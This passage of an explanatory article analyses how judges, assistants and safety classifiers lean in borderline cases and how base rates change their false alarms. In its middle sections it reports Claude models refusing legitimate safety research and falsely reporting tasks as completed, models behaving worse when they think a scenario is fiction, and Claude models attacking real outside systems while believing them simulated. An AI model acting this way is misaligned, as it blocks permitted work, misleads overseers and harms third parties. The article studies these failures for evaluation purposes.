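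Accuracy, precision and F1, the usual alternatives to balanced accuracy, have the drawback of depending on how common violations are in the labelled set. Precision and F1 also change if a developer treats "safe" instead of "violating" as the positive label. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked five models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Balanced accuracy was also the best choice when violations were very rare in the labelled set.

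This is a strong case for balanced accuracy, but it leaves out how a lean affects the number of answers needed to compare models. If a judge flags a share y of the answers, the number needed to detect a given true difference is proportional to y(1 − y)/J². The eager and reluctant detectors both have J = 0.80. But if one model breaks a rule in 1% of its answers and another in 2%, the eager detector flags about 20% of answers and the reluctant one about 2%. The eager detector then needs about seven times as many answers to show the difference, because its many false alarms add noise. The simulations drew the models' violation rates from between 1% and 50%, so few of them tested behaviour this rare.

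The argument also requires the judge to have the same error rates for every model, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which unequal error rates reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind.

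Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49 points). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. A version of prediction-powered inference that used labelled answers from each model got the direction right, but it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them, and making weaker claims if the values are low or differ greatly.

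### The better judge can be the worse filter

Collot and colleagues compared two real judges on 1,000 labelled answers, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge B scored higher on accuracy and F1, but they call Judge A the better judge, and it scored higher on balanced accuracy. The last three rows of the table show the calculated results of using each judge to filter a million answers if 1% were violations.

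| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Violations caught, out of 10,000 | 7,600 | 5,700 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 148,500 | 79,200 |
| Precision | 4.9% | 6.7% |

Judge A catches 1,900 more violations than Judge B and wrongly flags 69,300 more harmless answers, or about 36 for each extra catch. Judge A is the better filter only if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between 14 and 36 times as bad, Judge B is better, and if it is less than 14 times as bad, letting everything pass is better than using either judge. In the labelled set, where violations were more common, Judge A wrongly flagged only four more harmless answers for each extra catch. At a violation rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 370 more for each extra catch.

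Collot and colleagues advise developers to look at the separate error rates as well as balanced accuracy, and note that a judge with a higher score can still raise more false alarms. A company that chose Judge A to compare models and later used it to block individual answers would need to reconsider its choice of judge, or at least reset Judge A's threshold.

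## Leans in how assistants act

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude mostly acts rather than returning labels as a judge or safety classifier does, but many of its actions depend on sorting a case into one of two kinds. It decides whether to agree with a user or object, whether to help or refuse, and whether to treat a situation as real or staged. Like a classifier, it has a lean if it usually resolves doubt in the same direction.

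The comparison holds only under three conditions. There must be two kinds of situation that call for different responses, such as users who are right and users who are wrong. The tendency must persist across many situations of both kinds, because a few odd answers could be chance. The test must also give both kinds equal weight, which many tests of behaviour do not. For example, a test of flattery may contain only users who are wrong, so an assistant that objects to everyone gets a perfect score.

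Most researchers outside the AI companies can't see real conversations, so they can measure a lean in a test but often have to calculate its effect in real use.

### Choosing by position

An assistant that picks the better of two answers, or one flight from a list, may favour an option because of its position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight language-model judges for this preference. The July 2026 audit swapped the order of the two answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, and counted how many verdicts changed. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax models.

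A judge that changes its verdict when two answers are swapped has chosen the same position both times. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Suppose it always chose the first position in those cases, and that it is comparing two equally good models, so its other 85.3% of verdicts split evenly. If a developer shows each model first half the time, each wins 50% of the comparisons and the position preference cancels out. If the developer always shows the new model first, that model wins 57% of the comparisons without being any better. Under the same assumptions, the figure for Qwen3-1.7B would be 66%.

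These two figures are upper limits because the share of changed verdicts doesn't show which position a judge prefers. If the changes favoured each position equally often, there would be no lean. The inflated win rates are also calculated rather than measured, unlike the changed verdicts.

Whether a preference for the first position does harm depends on how often the better answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 14.7% of pairs regardless of order, and in the rest gives a verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped and is right 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 84% if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs. Accuracy is 90% in a list already sorted by quality, where the better answer comes first nine times out of ten, and 78% if the better answer comes first only one time in ten.

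Yang and colleagues also padded answers with harmless filler, and all the judges they describe showed some preference for the padded version. Swapping the answers does not remove this preference, because the extra length moves with the answer. Asking the same judge several times hardly helps either. A majority of five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes.

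### Correcting a preferred answer

A preference for one answer can also attach to the word "no" or the letter "B". Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, measured such preferences in 12 open models and proposed a simple correction. Their test sets hold equal numbers of each right answer, so an unbiased model should give each answer equally often. They measure the bias as the distance between the model's mix of answers and an even mix. For yes/no questions this is just

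bias = |share of "yes" answers − 50%|

For the correction, a tester takes about 100 labelled questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no", and averages the log-probability that the model assigns to each answer. The tester then subtracts these averages from the model's log-probabilities for each new question and picks the answer with the higher result.

Suppose the score for "yes" averages −2.0 and the score for "no" averages −0.5. On a new question, "yes" gets −1.2 and "no" gets −0.8, so the uncorrected answer is "no". Subtracting each answer's average leaves +0.8 for "yes" and −0.3 for "no", so the corrected answer is "yes", because its score was much higher than usual. In signal detection terms, the correction moves the threshold to roughly the midpoint between the two curves.

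The table shows the effect on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which answered reading-comprehension questions from the bAbI dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and bias, assuming that both versions leaned towards "no", as Bhatt and Ivanova found for yes/no questions in general.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias | Wrongly answers "no" | Wrongly answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
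| Base model | 59.0% | 0.410 | 82% | 0% |
| Base model, corrected | 87.9% | 0.009 | about 12% | about 12% |
| Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 0.131 | 27% | under 1% |
| Instruction-tuned, corrected | 88.7% | 0.011 | about 11% | about 11% |

The base model's first score greatly understated its ability. The instruction-tuned version is a better example of a hidden lean, because the correction raised its accuracy by only 2.1 points but cut one error rate by more than half and raised the other from almost zero to 11%.

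That second change could do harm in use. If "no" were the right answer to 95% of real questions, the uncorrected instruction-tuned model would be wrong about 1.6% of the time and the corrected one about 11% of the time. RBCorr removes the lean for a balanced population, so an operator whose questions have a different mix of right answers would still have to move the threshold afterwards. Bhatt and Ivanova present the method partly as a fairer way to compare what models can do, and a balanced population makes sense for that purpose.

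The correction also has to be measured again for almost every use. The researchers counted a transfer as successful if a correction from one setting kept at least 80% of its benefit in another. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of those between models or between prompts. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where the two Llama models had little bias to begin with, the correction changed accuracy by less than one point. It also needs log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It works only when the model chooses from a fixed set of short answers, so nobody can apply it directly to long replies in which an assistant tactfully agrees with the user.

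### Agreeing with users

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which the assistant repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement, which looks the same from outside but repeats a true one. An assistant that leans towards agreeing does well when users are right and badly when they are wrong.

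In an invented example, an agreeable assistant objects to 60% of false claims and 2% of true ones, while a contrary assistant objects to 98% of false claims and 40% of true ones. Both are 79% accurate if half of users' claims are true.

| Share of claims that are false | Agreeable assistant responds wrongly | Contrary assistant responds wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 38.1% |
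| 80% | 32.4% | 9.6% |

Engineers who describe their own systems may be right about 95% of the time, and people who repeat rumours about a new medicine may be wrong about 80% of the time. The same assistant may serve both groups. These calculated effects leave out how much harm each kind of error does. Agreeing with a false belief about medicine may matter far more than objecting unnecessarily to an engineer.

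Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested both sides of 25 topics on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The prompt asked the model to answer like a friend in a casual conversation. For example, the user said in some trials that cats are better than dogs, and in others that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics the model agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time, and its average agreement on these topics was 93%. But when the topic was a well-established fact, it agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, and with true ones between 55% and 100% of the time.

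Most of the seven topics were matters of taste, where neither user is wrong, so agreeing with both does little direct harm. But we would expect this pattern from a lean, which shows mainly in doubtful cases. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions with right answers. Models gave in to the user more often when their own answer had been wrong, perhaps because they were less sure of it, but they also abandoned some correct answers.

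Testing only one side of a question can make an opinion look like a lean. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the opposite view about as often, which suggests an opinion rather than flattery.

One-sided tests can also make a bad remedy look good. Buchan tried to reduce sycophancy by steering, the technique that Dong and colleagues used to shift a lean. Agreement on the seven topics fell by 89%. A test using only false claims would have shown no side effects, because the model already rejected nearly all such claims. But agreement with true claims also fell, from about 96% to 82% on the established facts used for this comparison. If 95% of users' factual claims are true, this drop implies about 13 more wrongful objections per 100 claims, while the steering would prevent almost no wrongful agreement.

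### Refusing doubtful requests

An assistant deciding whether to help acts as a classifier, with harmful requests as the positive cases and refusals as the flags. When harmful requests are rare, even an assistant that scores well on a balanced test set may therefore refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

A classifier's flag may go to a moderator, but an assistant's refusal usually takes effect at once. Users, including those with bad intentions, can then explain or rephrase their requests.

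Wrong refusals also add up over a long task, as false alarms do for a user who sends many messages. An assistant that wrongly refuses 0.5% of steps has a 39% chance of refusing at least once in a harmless 100-step task, if the refusals are independent.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and incidentally found many refusals. The researchers work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They placed the models in a simulated AI company, where another model played the staff and supplied tool results. The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant itself was the model to be changed, and whether it worked alone.

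The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, such as work to make models less inclined to preserve themselves. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The aim of the research influenced refusals the most, while whether the assistant was itself the model to be changed made little difference overall. When working alone, the two models that refused often sometimes reported completing tasks they had not attempted, which an operator could easily overlook.

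Those results do not establish a lean by themselves. The scenarios had no matching set of requests that the models ought to refuse, so they cannot show whether the models were too cautious or just poor at recognising legitimate research. Some objections were also defensible, as when the models sometimes said that people at the company should approve changes to a model already in use. The model playing the staff had also been told to look for misbehaviour, which led it to make some harmless tasks more worrying. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematical performance into one about doing students' homework.

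Souly and colleagues also ran into two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text because it described the test scenarios. In another project, it declined to help edit transcripts until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and the Opus preview refused even then. These refusals did real harm, but on a small scale, and two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Campbell and colleagues provide better evidence that refusals obstruct legitimate work. Models refused 12.2% of the competition requests in their study.

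### Suspecting a test

Many models can tell when a conversation is part of a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness* and worry that a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. A model can also mistake a real conversation for a test.

In the largest measurement, from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). GPT-5.2 correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in each of six groups of tests. It also wrongly labelled 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations as tests.

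On a balanced set, these rates would give a score of about 97%. But if one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only 1.8% of the conversations GPT-5.2 called tests would actually be tests. The true share of tests is unknown, but almost all of ChatGPT's conversations are with real users.

This calculation greatly overstates how often the model acts on such a suspicion, because the researchers asked it directly. When they searched its reasoning during real conversations, they found explicit statements that its alignment was being tested in only 0.018% of them, about one three-hundredth of the rate when asked. Even if the model misbehaved every time it made such a statement, this would affect 18 conversations in 100,000. The true figure could be higher, since the model may have suspicions that it does not write down. Some of the suspicions in the 5.38% are also understandable, because many of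 those conversations came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

Other studies have found that models suspect real material of being a test much more often. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, six models answered "test" about half the time.

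The area under the curve cannot reveal such a lean because it depends only on how a model ranks transcripts. A model that gave every test transcript a score of 1.0 and every real one 0.8 would have a perfect area of 1.0, yet it would rate every real session as more likely than not to be a test. Li and colleagues chose the measure for this property. A question that mentions tests may raise a model's scores for all transcripts, and if it raises them by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The measure is a sensible way to assess skill, but it discards how high the scores are, which someone interested in real use would need to know.

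Souly and colleagues used another method that isolates skill. They showed Claude models two coding sessions, a real one from their institute and a simulated one based on similar tasks, and asked which was more likely to be a test. They randomized the order to cancel any preference for position. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. A model that would call every session a test still has to choose one of the two, so this design cannot show a lean either. When the researchers asked about one session at a time, the models labeled real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates.

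Ivanov, a researcher who builds realistic tests, considers it acceptable if models suspect they are being tested during real use. If a model is equally suspicious in both settings, its behaviour in the test is informative about its behaviour in use. This argument is sound for measurement, but the suspicion remains in every real conversation, so its effect on behaviour there matters too.

The effect can go either way, according to Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. The researchers gave Gemini scenarios in which it could cheat, falsify records or blackmail someone, and sorted the runs by how the model described the situation in its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it thought it faced a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought the situation was a puzzle or fiction. The researchers have not shown that these beliefs caused the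 behaviour.

Some evidence comes from ordinary use. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a real newsletter it was editing as obviously fictional. It treated the stated date, 18 November 2025, as being in the future and GPT-5 as nonexistent. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in such cases but spent a lot of time working through imaginary explanations. Both are accounts by individual users, and the harm they describe is mostly wasted effort.

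The most serious harm came from four incidents, investigated by Anthropic, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

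Almost every exercise of this kind is simulated, so a model that always concluded "simulated" would nearly always be right. It would be wrong only in the rare case where the system is real, which is when the error does the most damage. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the same outputs without the preceding context, so lack of skill does not seem to explain the mistake.

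But belief alone does not explain what the model did. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Recklessness therefore caused some of the damage, but nobody has determined how much was due to it and how much to the mistaken belief. Similarly, after an agent took harmful action on the internet during one of the UK AISI's own tests, the institute could not say how far the agent had believed the situation was fictional.

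### Reading the base rate from context

A model can't infer from a balanced test how common each kind of case will be in use, but in real conversations it may be able to infer a good deal about this from the operator's instructions, the earlier messages and the user's evident expertise. A capable assistant might therefore lean one way in a test and another way in use, and calculations based on the test's error rates would then be wrong.

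Context can change a lean. In Buchan's study, agreement fell from about 93% with the casual prompt to 5% when a neutral prompt asked whether the model agreed, and to 2% when the prompt told it to answer as an expert. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how sycophancy varies with the prompt, found that some models flatter a great deal under a neutral prompt but change little when it is reworded, while others flatter less but change more.

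None of this shows that the lean moves in the right direction. A casual tone is weak evidence of whether a user is right, yet it changed agreement by almost 90 percentage points. A model that rejects both "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse has arguably replaced a lean towards agreeing with one towards objecting. In Laubrock's experiments, small models over- or underreacted to a stated base rate, which gives further reason for doubt. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the context was false, and the models gave it too much weight.

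The objection does mean that developers can't assume a lean persists. Bhatt and Ivanova's study supports this, since a correction measured with one prompt rarely worked with another. To find out how an assistant leans in use, developers have to measure it in conversations like those it will have. Williams and colleagues did this by taking real conversations and having GPT-5.2 write a new last reply to each. When asked, the model classified 5.12% of these conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the originals and about 99% of ordinary tests.

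## What deployed safety classifiers show

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on how their safety classifiers behave on real traffic, which outside researchers rarely see. Most give either the share of traffic that a classifier flags or the share of its flags that reviewers confirm. Neither share is a detection rate or a false alarm rate, although they sometimes limit what those rates could be.

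### Refusals added by Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude models to stop them from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers trained it on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A prototype refused too many harmless requests, so they adjusted the thresholds and the training data. They then tested the revised classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals.

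Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that this 0.38-point increase in refusals was not statistically significant. But if a 95% confidence interval centred on 0.38 points includes zero, it also reaches at least 0.76 points, so the true increase could have been twice the estimate. In a million conversations, an increase of 0.38 points means 3,800 extra refusals, and 0.76 points means 7,600.

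*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. This was measured in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier judges real traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the first version. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure was the increase in refusals on a small sample of consumer chats, while the new one is the share of requests flagged in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

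Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as a flag rate on production traffic, while the company's summary describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so when harm is rare, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. The summary may therefore overstate the false alarm rate, but the figure is good evidence that false alarms were rare on this traffic.

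The flag rate alone doesn't show how many of a classifier's flags are correct or how many harmful requests it misses. A classifier that flags 0.05% of requests could be choosing them at random. If it catches every harmful request, 2% of its flags are correct when one request in 100,000 is harmful, and 80% are correct when one in 2,500 is.

Cunningham and colleagues also set some of their thresholds using ordinary traffic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They chose the threshold at which a classifier flagged 0.1% of it. Nearly all of these conversations are presumably harmless, as in actual use, so this method avoids the main problem with a balanced test set. But it sets how many flags the company will tolerate without specifying how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

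### A cheap screen before a stronger classifier

The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Either could block an answer, so their false alarms added up. The next version runs two classifiers in sequence and blocks an answer only if the second one flags it. In one version of this design, a light classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a stronger one. Anthropic explains that the first stage can have a higher false alarm rate because the exchanges it flags go to the second classifier instead of being refused.

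Screening also raises the base rate for the second classifier, as user reports do for a moderation team. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. The screen flags 99% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. The second classifier then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.4% of the harmless ones. (Apart from the 10%, these numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share harmful |
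|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Passed on by the screen | 99 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Blocked by the second classifier | 94 | 400 | 19% |

If the screen refused requests itself, it would turn away about 100,000 harmless ones. With the second stage, the system blocks 494 exchanges, close to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system. The second classifier sees a base rate of

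base rate after screening = π × detection rate of the screen / share passed on

A screen that forwards 10% of traffic can therefore raise the base rate at most tenfold. Harmful exchanges are still rare in the second queue, and in this example about four out of five blocks are wrong.

The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the screen flags, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the screen misses. The screen ought therefore to lean towards flagging. The invented screen has a skill (d′) of 3.6 and a lean (c) of −0.5, and it scores 94.5% on a balanced test. With a neutral threshold it would score 96.4%, but it would miss 3.6% of harmful exchanges instead of 1%. A developer who chose the threshold by balanced accuracy would therefore miss more harmful exchanges in order to send fewer exchanges to the second classifier.

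Screening reduces false alarms only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the screen also flags every harmless exchange that the second classifier wrongly flags, the system raises as many false alarms as the second classifier would alone, and the screen only saves money. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign that the mistakes differ, because classifiers that read the text and simple probes that read the model's internal activations picked up partly different signals.

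Saving compute was the main reason for the design. The light classifier uses about a third as much compute as the stronger one. If the stronger classifier uses one unit per exchange, screening 100 exchanges takes about 33 units, and running the stronger classifier on the 10 it reads takes another 10. The screen therefore uses 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. In the final system they replaced the light classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations that Claude makes anyway. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

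### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, as well as distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, which is a reason to accept more false alarms.

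Flags add up over a session's requests, so the figure Anthropic gave at launch, less than 5% of sessions, can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers. If each session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, flagging 0.26% of requests would be enough to affect 5% of sessions.

The two systems also define a positive case differently. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, even with overly broad safeguards, so it had the model reroute most requests related to biology and chemistry. A pupil's question about photosynthesis is harmless but falls within that area. Flagging it is a false alarm only if "positive" means dangerous rather than related to biology.

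A small outside test of Fable 5 by seconds0 shows how much the average hides. It used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| All 120 questions | 43 of 120 (36%) |

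Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions, chance could explain the difference between school biology and virology, but not the one between biology and mathematics.

The overall 36% depends on the mix of subjects, and another mix could have produced almost any figure. The 36% is also compatible with Anthropic's 5%. Outside mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the classifiers blocked 43 of 75 questions, or 57%. If 5% of real sessions contained one such question and the rest contained none, Fable 5 would hand over about 3% of sessions, but a biology teacher would still lose the new model for most questions.

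According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The share it passed on varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes a test run the day after Anthropic restored access to the model following a temporary suspension. In that test, 9 of 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. The testers scored those nine as zero, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, which reflects the classifiers more than the model's ability to debug.

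Researchers also objected to a safeguard, at first hidden from users, for requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement reported in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic argued that hidden safeguards are harder to probe, so it could target them more narrowly and have very few false positives. That may be true, but people who don't know a classifier has flagged them can't report a mistake, so secrecy also removes one way to check the false-positive rate.

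Anthropic made this safeguard visible and, Silicon Canals reports, conceded to The Register that it had set the safeguards too strictly. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. If the update let no additional dangerous requests through, at least 85% of the earlier biology rerouting was unnecessary. The 85% figure isn't enough to tell whether it did, because raising the threshold would also reduce rerouting but miss more dangerous requests.

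By September, Anthropic's help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, along with distillation and the development of advanced models. The company now charges for requests it blocks in these three categories before the model has answered, to discourage coordinated attempts to defeat the safeguards. It doesn't charge for blocks at that stage in other categories. False alarms in biology have become rarer, but users now pay for those that occur before the model answers.

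### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier that looks for child sexual abuse in images, including AI-generated ones. It is meant for images that nobody has identified before. Companies find known images by comparing digital fingerprints. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for any classifier of this kind. (ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch.)

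The card covers tests on stored images and tests on live traffic separately and, according to ROOST, explains why precision can look very different on the two. The difference in base rate is enough to cause this, even if the error rates stay the same.

OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. OpenAI said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to be abusive. This follows from the first estimate and is not separate evidence, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

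This is stronger evidence than most company figures. Both tools were tested on the same images, so a difference in base rate cannot explain the result. A higher threshold can't easily explain it either, because that would normally miss more abusive images as well as reduce false alarms. The new classifier seems to be better at telling abusive images from harmless ones.

The comparison also limits how good the old tool can have been. Among 100 images that it flagged, the number of abusive ones can't have been much above 52, or the new classifier could not find as many with 52 flags. Roughly half or more of the old tool's flags were therefore wrong. How much the new tool reduces false alarms depends on the old precision:

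| Old precision | Old false alarms per 100 old flags | New false alarms | Reduction | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 47 | 51% | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 60% | 38% |
| 40% | 60 | 12 | 80% | 77% |

To plan how many reviewers it needs, a company would have to know which row it is in, and it can't work that out from "twice as likely."

### Why two partners' figures differ

Several companies tried the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, 25% of flagged cases led to a ban. As odds, these rates are about 2.6 to 1 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 7.7. Any one of three causes could produce that difference alone, so the percentages don't show that the classifier works three times as well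 at fal.

A classifier's precision depends partly on the base rate. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision is 72% if about one image in 350 is abusive and 25% if about one in 2,700 is. Base rates could easily differ that much between two services with different users.

The threshold could also explain the gap, since fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags. If a stricter threshold cut the detection rate from 90% to 69% and the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, precision at the lower of the two base rates would rise from 25% to 72%.

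Finally, the companies counted different things. A reviewer at fal decided whether an image was abusive, while invideo AI counted bans. If 72 of 100 flagged cases were abusive and about a third of those led to a ban, the ban rate would be 25%. A company might decide against a ban because the evidence is unclear, or it might ban someone for breaking a different rule.

A third partner, the moderation company SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a detection rate, so it can't be compared with the other two figures.

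Definitions also differ between products. Tech Policy Press reports that some developers of tools for detecting child abuse images train on real abuse images, with the help of organisations that may lawfully hold them. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimate, which misses abuse if the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Precision figures for the two kinds of product are not directly comparable, because the products detect different things.

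### Unequal detection between groups

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap that an average would hide. The classifier detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black people was therefore 2.5 to 4 times its miss rate for the other groups.

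If one abusive image in ten carried that tag and the classifier detected 88% of the others, its overall detection rate would be 85%. That figure would not reveal that the classifier misses almost four in ten of the tagged images. According to ROOST, the classifier also performs worse for the youngest children.

Determining whether the racial gap is a lean or a lack of skill requires the false alarm rate for each group as well as the detection rate. In the bell-curve model, abusive images tagged as Black score about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations lower than abusive images in the other groups. If harmless images of Black people also score that much lower, the classifier separates abusive from harmless images equally well in every group but leans towards passing images of Black people, and a lower threshold for that group would close the gap. If harmless images score the same in every group,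 the classifier is less skilled with images of Black people, and a lower threshold would wrongly flag more of them.

Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. They caution that the result applies to real use only if the test images are true to life, and that nobody can tell whether competing products do better, since their makers publish no such figures. (At least one of the reviewers, Camille François, works for ROOST, so the group is not wholly independent of the launch.)

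### Misses that nobody looks for

OpenAI's reviewers see little of what its classifiers let through. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a similar process, in which classifiers find new abuse images and specialists then confirm them. Good reasons for this include protecting users' privacy and limiting reviewers' exposure to distressing images. But reviewing only flagged content lets a company measure its classifier's precision, not its detection rate.

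Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million images and reviewers confirm 360 of them, a precision of 72%. The detection rate also depends on how many images the classifier missed among the 999,500 that no one has reviewed.

| Abusive share of the unflagged images | Abusive images missed | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 97% | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 78% | 72% |
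| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 72% |

The company's records would look the same in all three cases. A strong lean towards passing could look like a success, because a higher threshold usually raises precision. The company can find out more by labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic, though this is expensive when harm is rare.

Reviewers who compare two classifiers by checking only the images that at least one of them flagged can count the abusive images that one found and the other missed, but not those that both missed. If a developer trains a new classifier mostly on confirmed flags from an old one, the new one may learn to miss the same kinds of abusive images, and a test on the same material would not reveal this.

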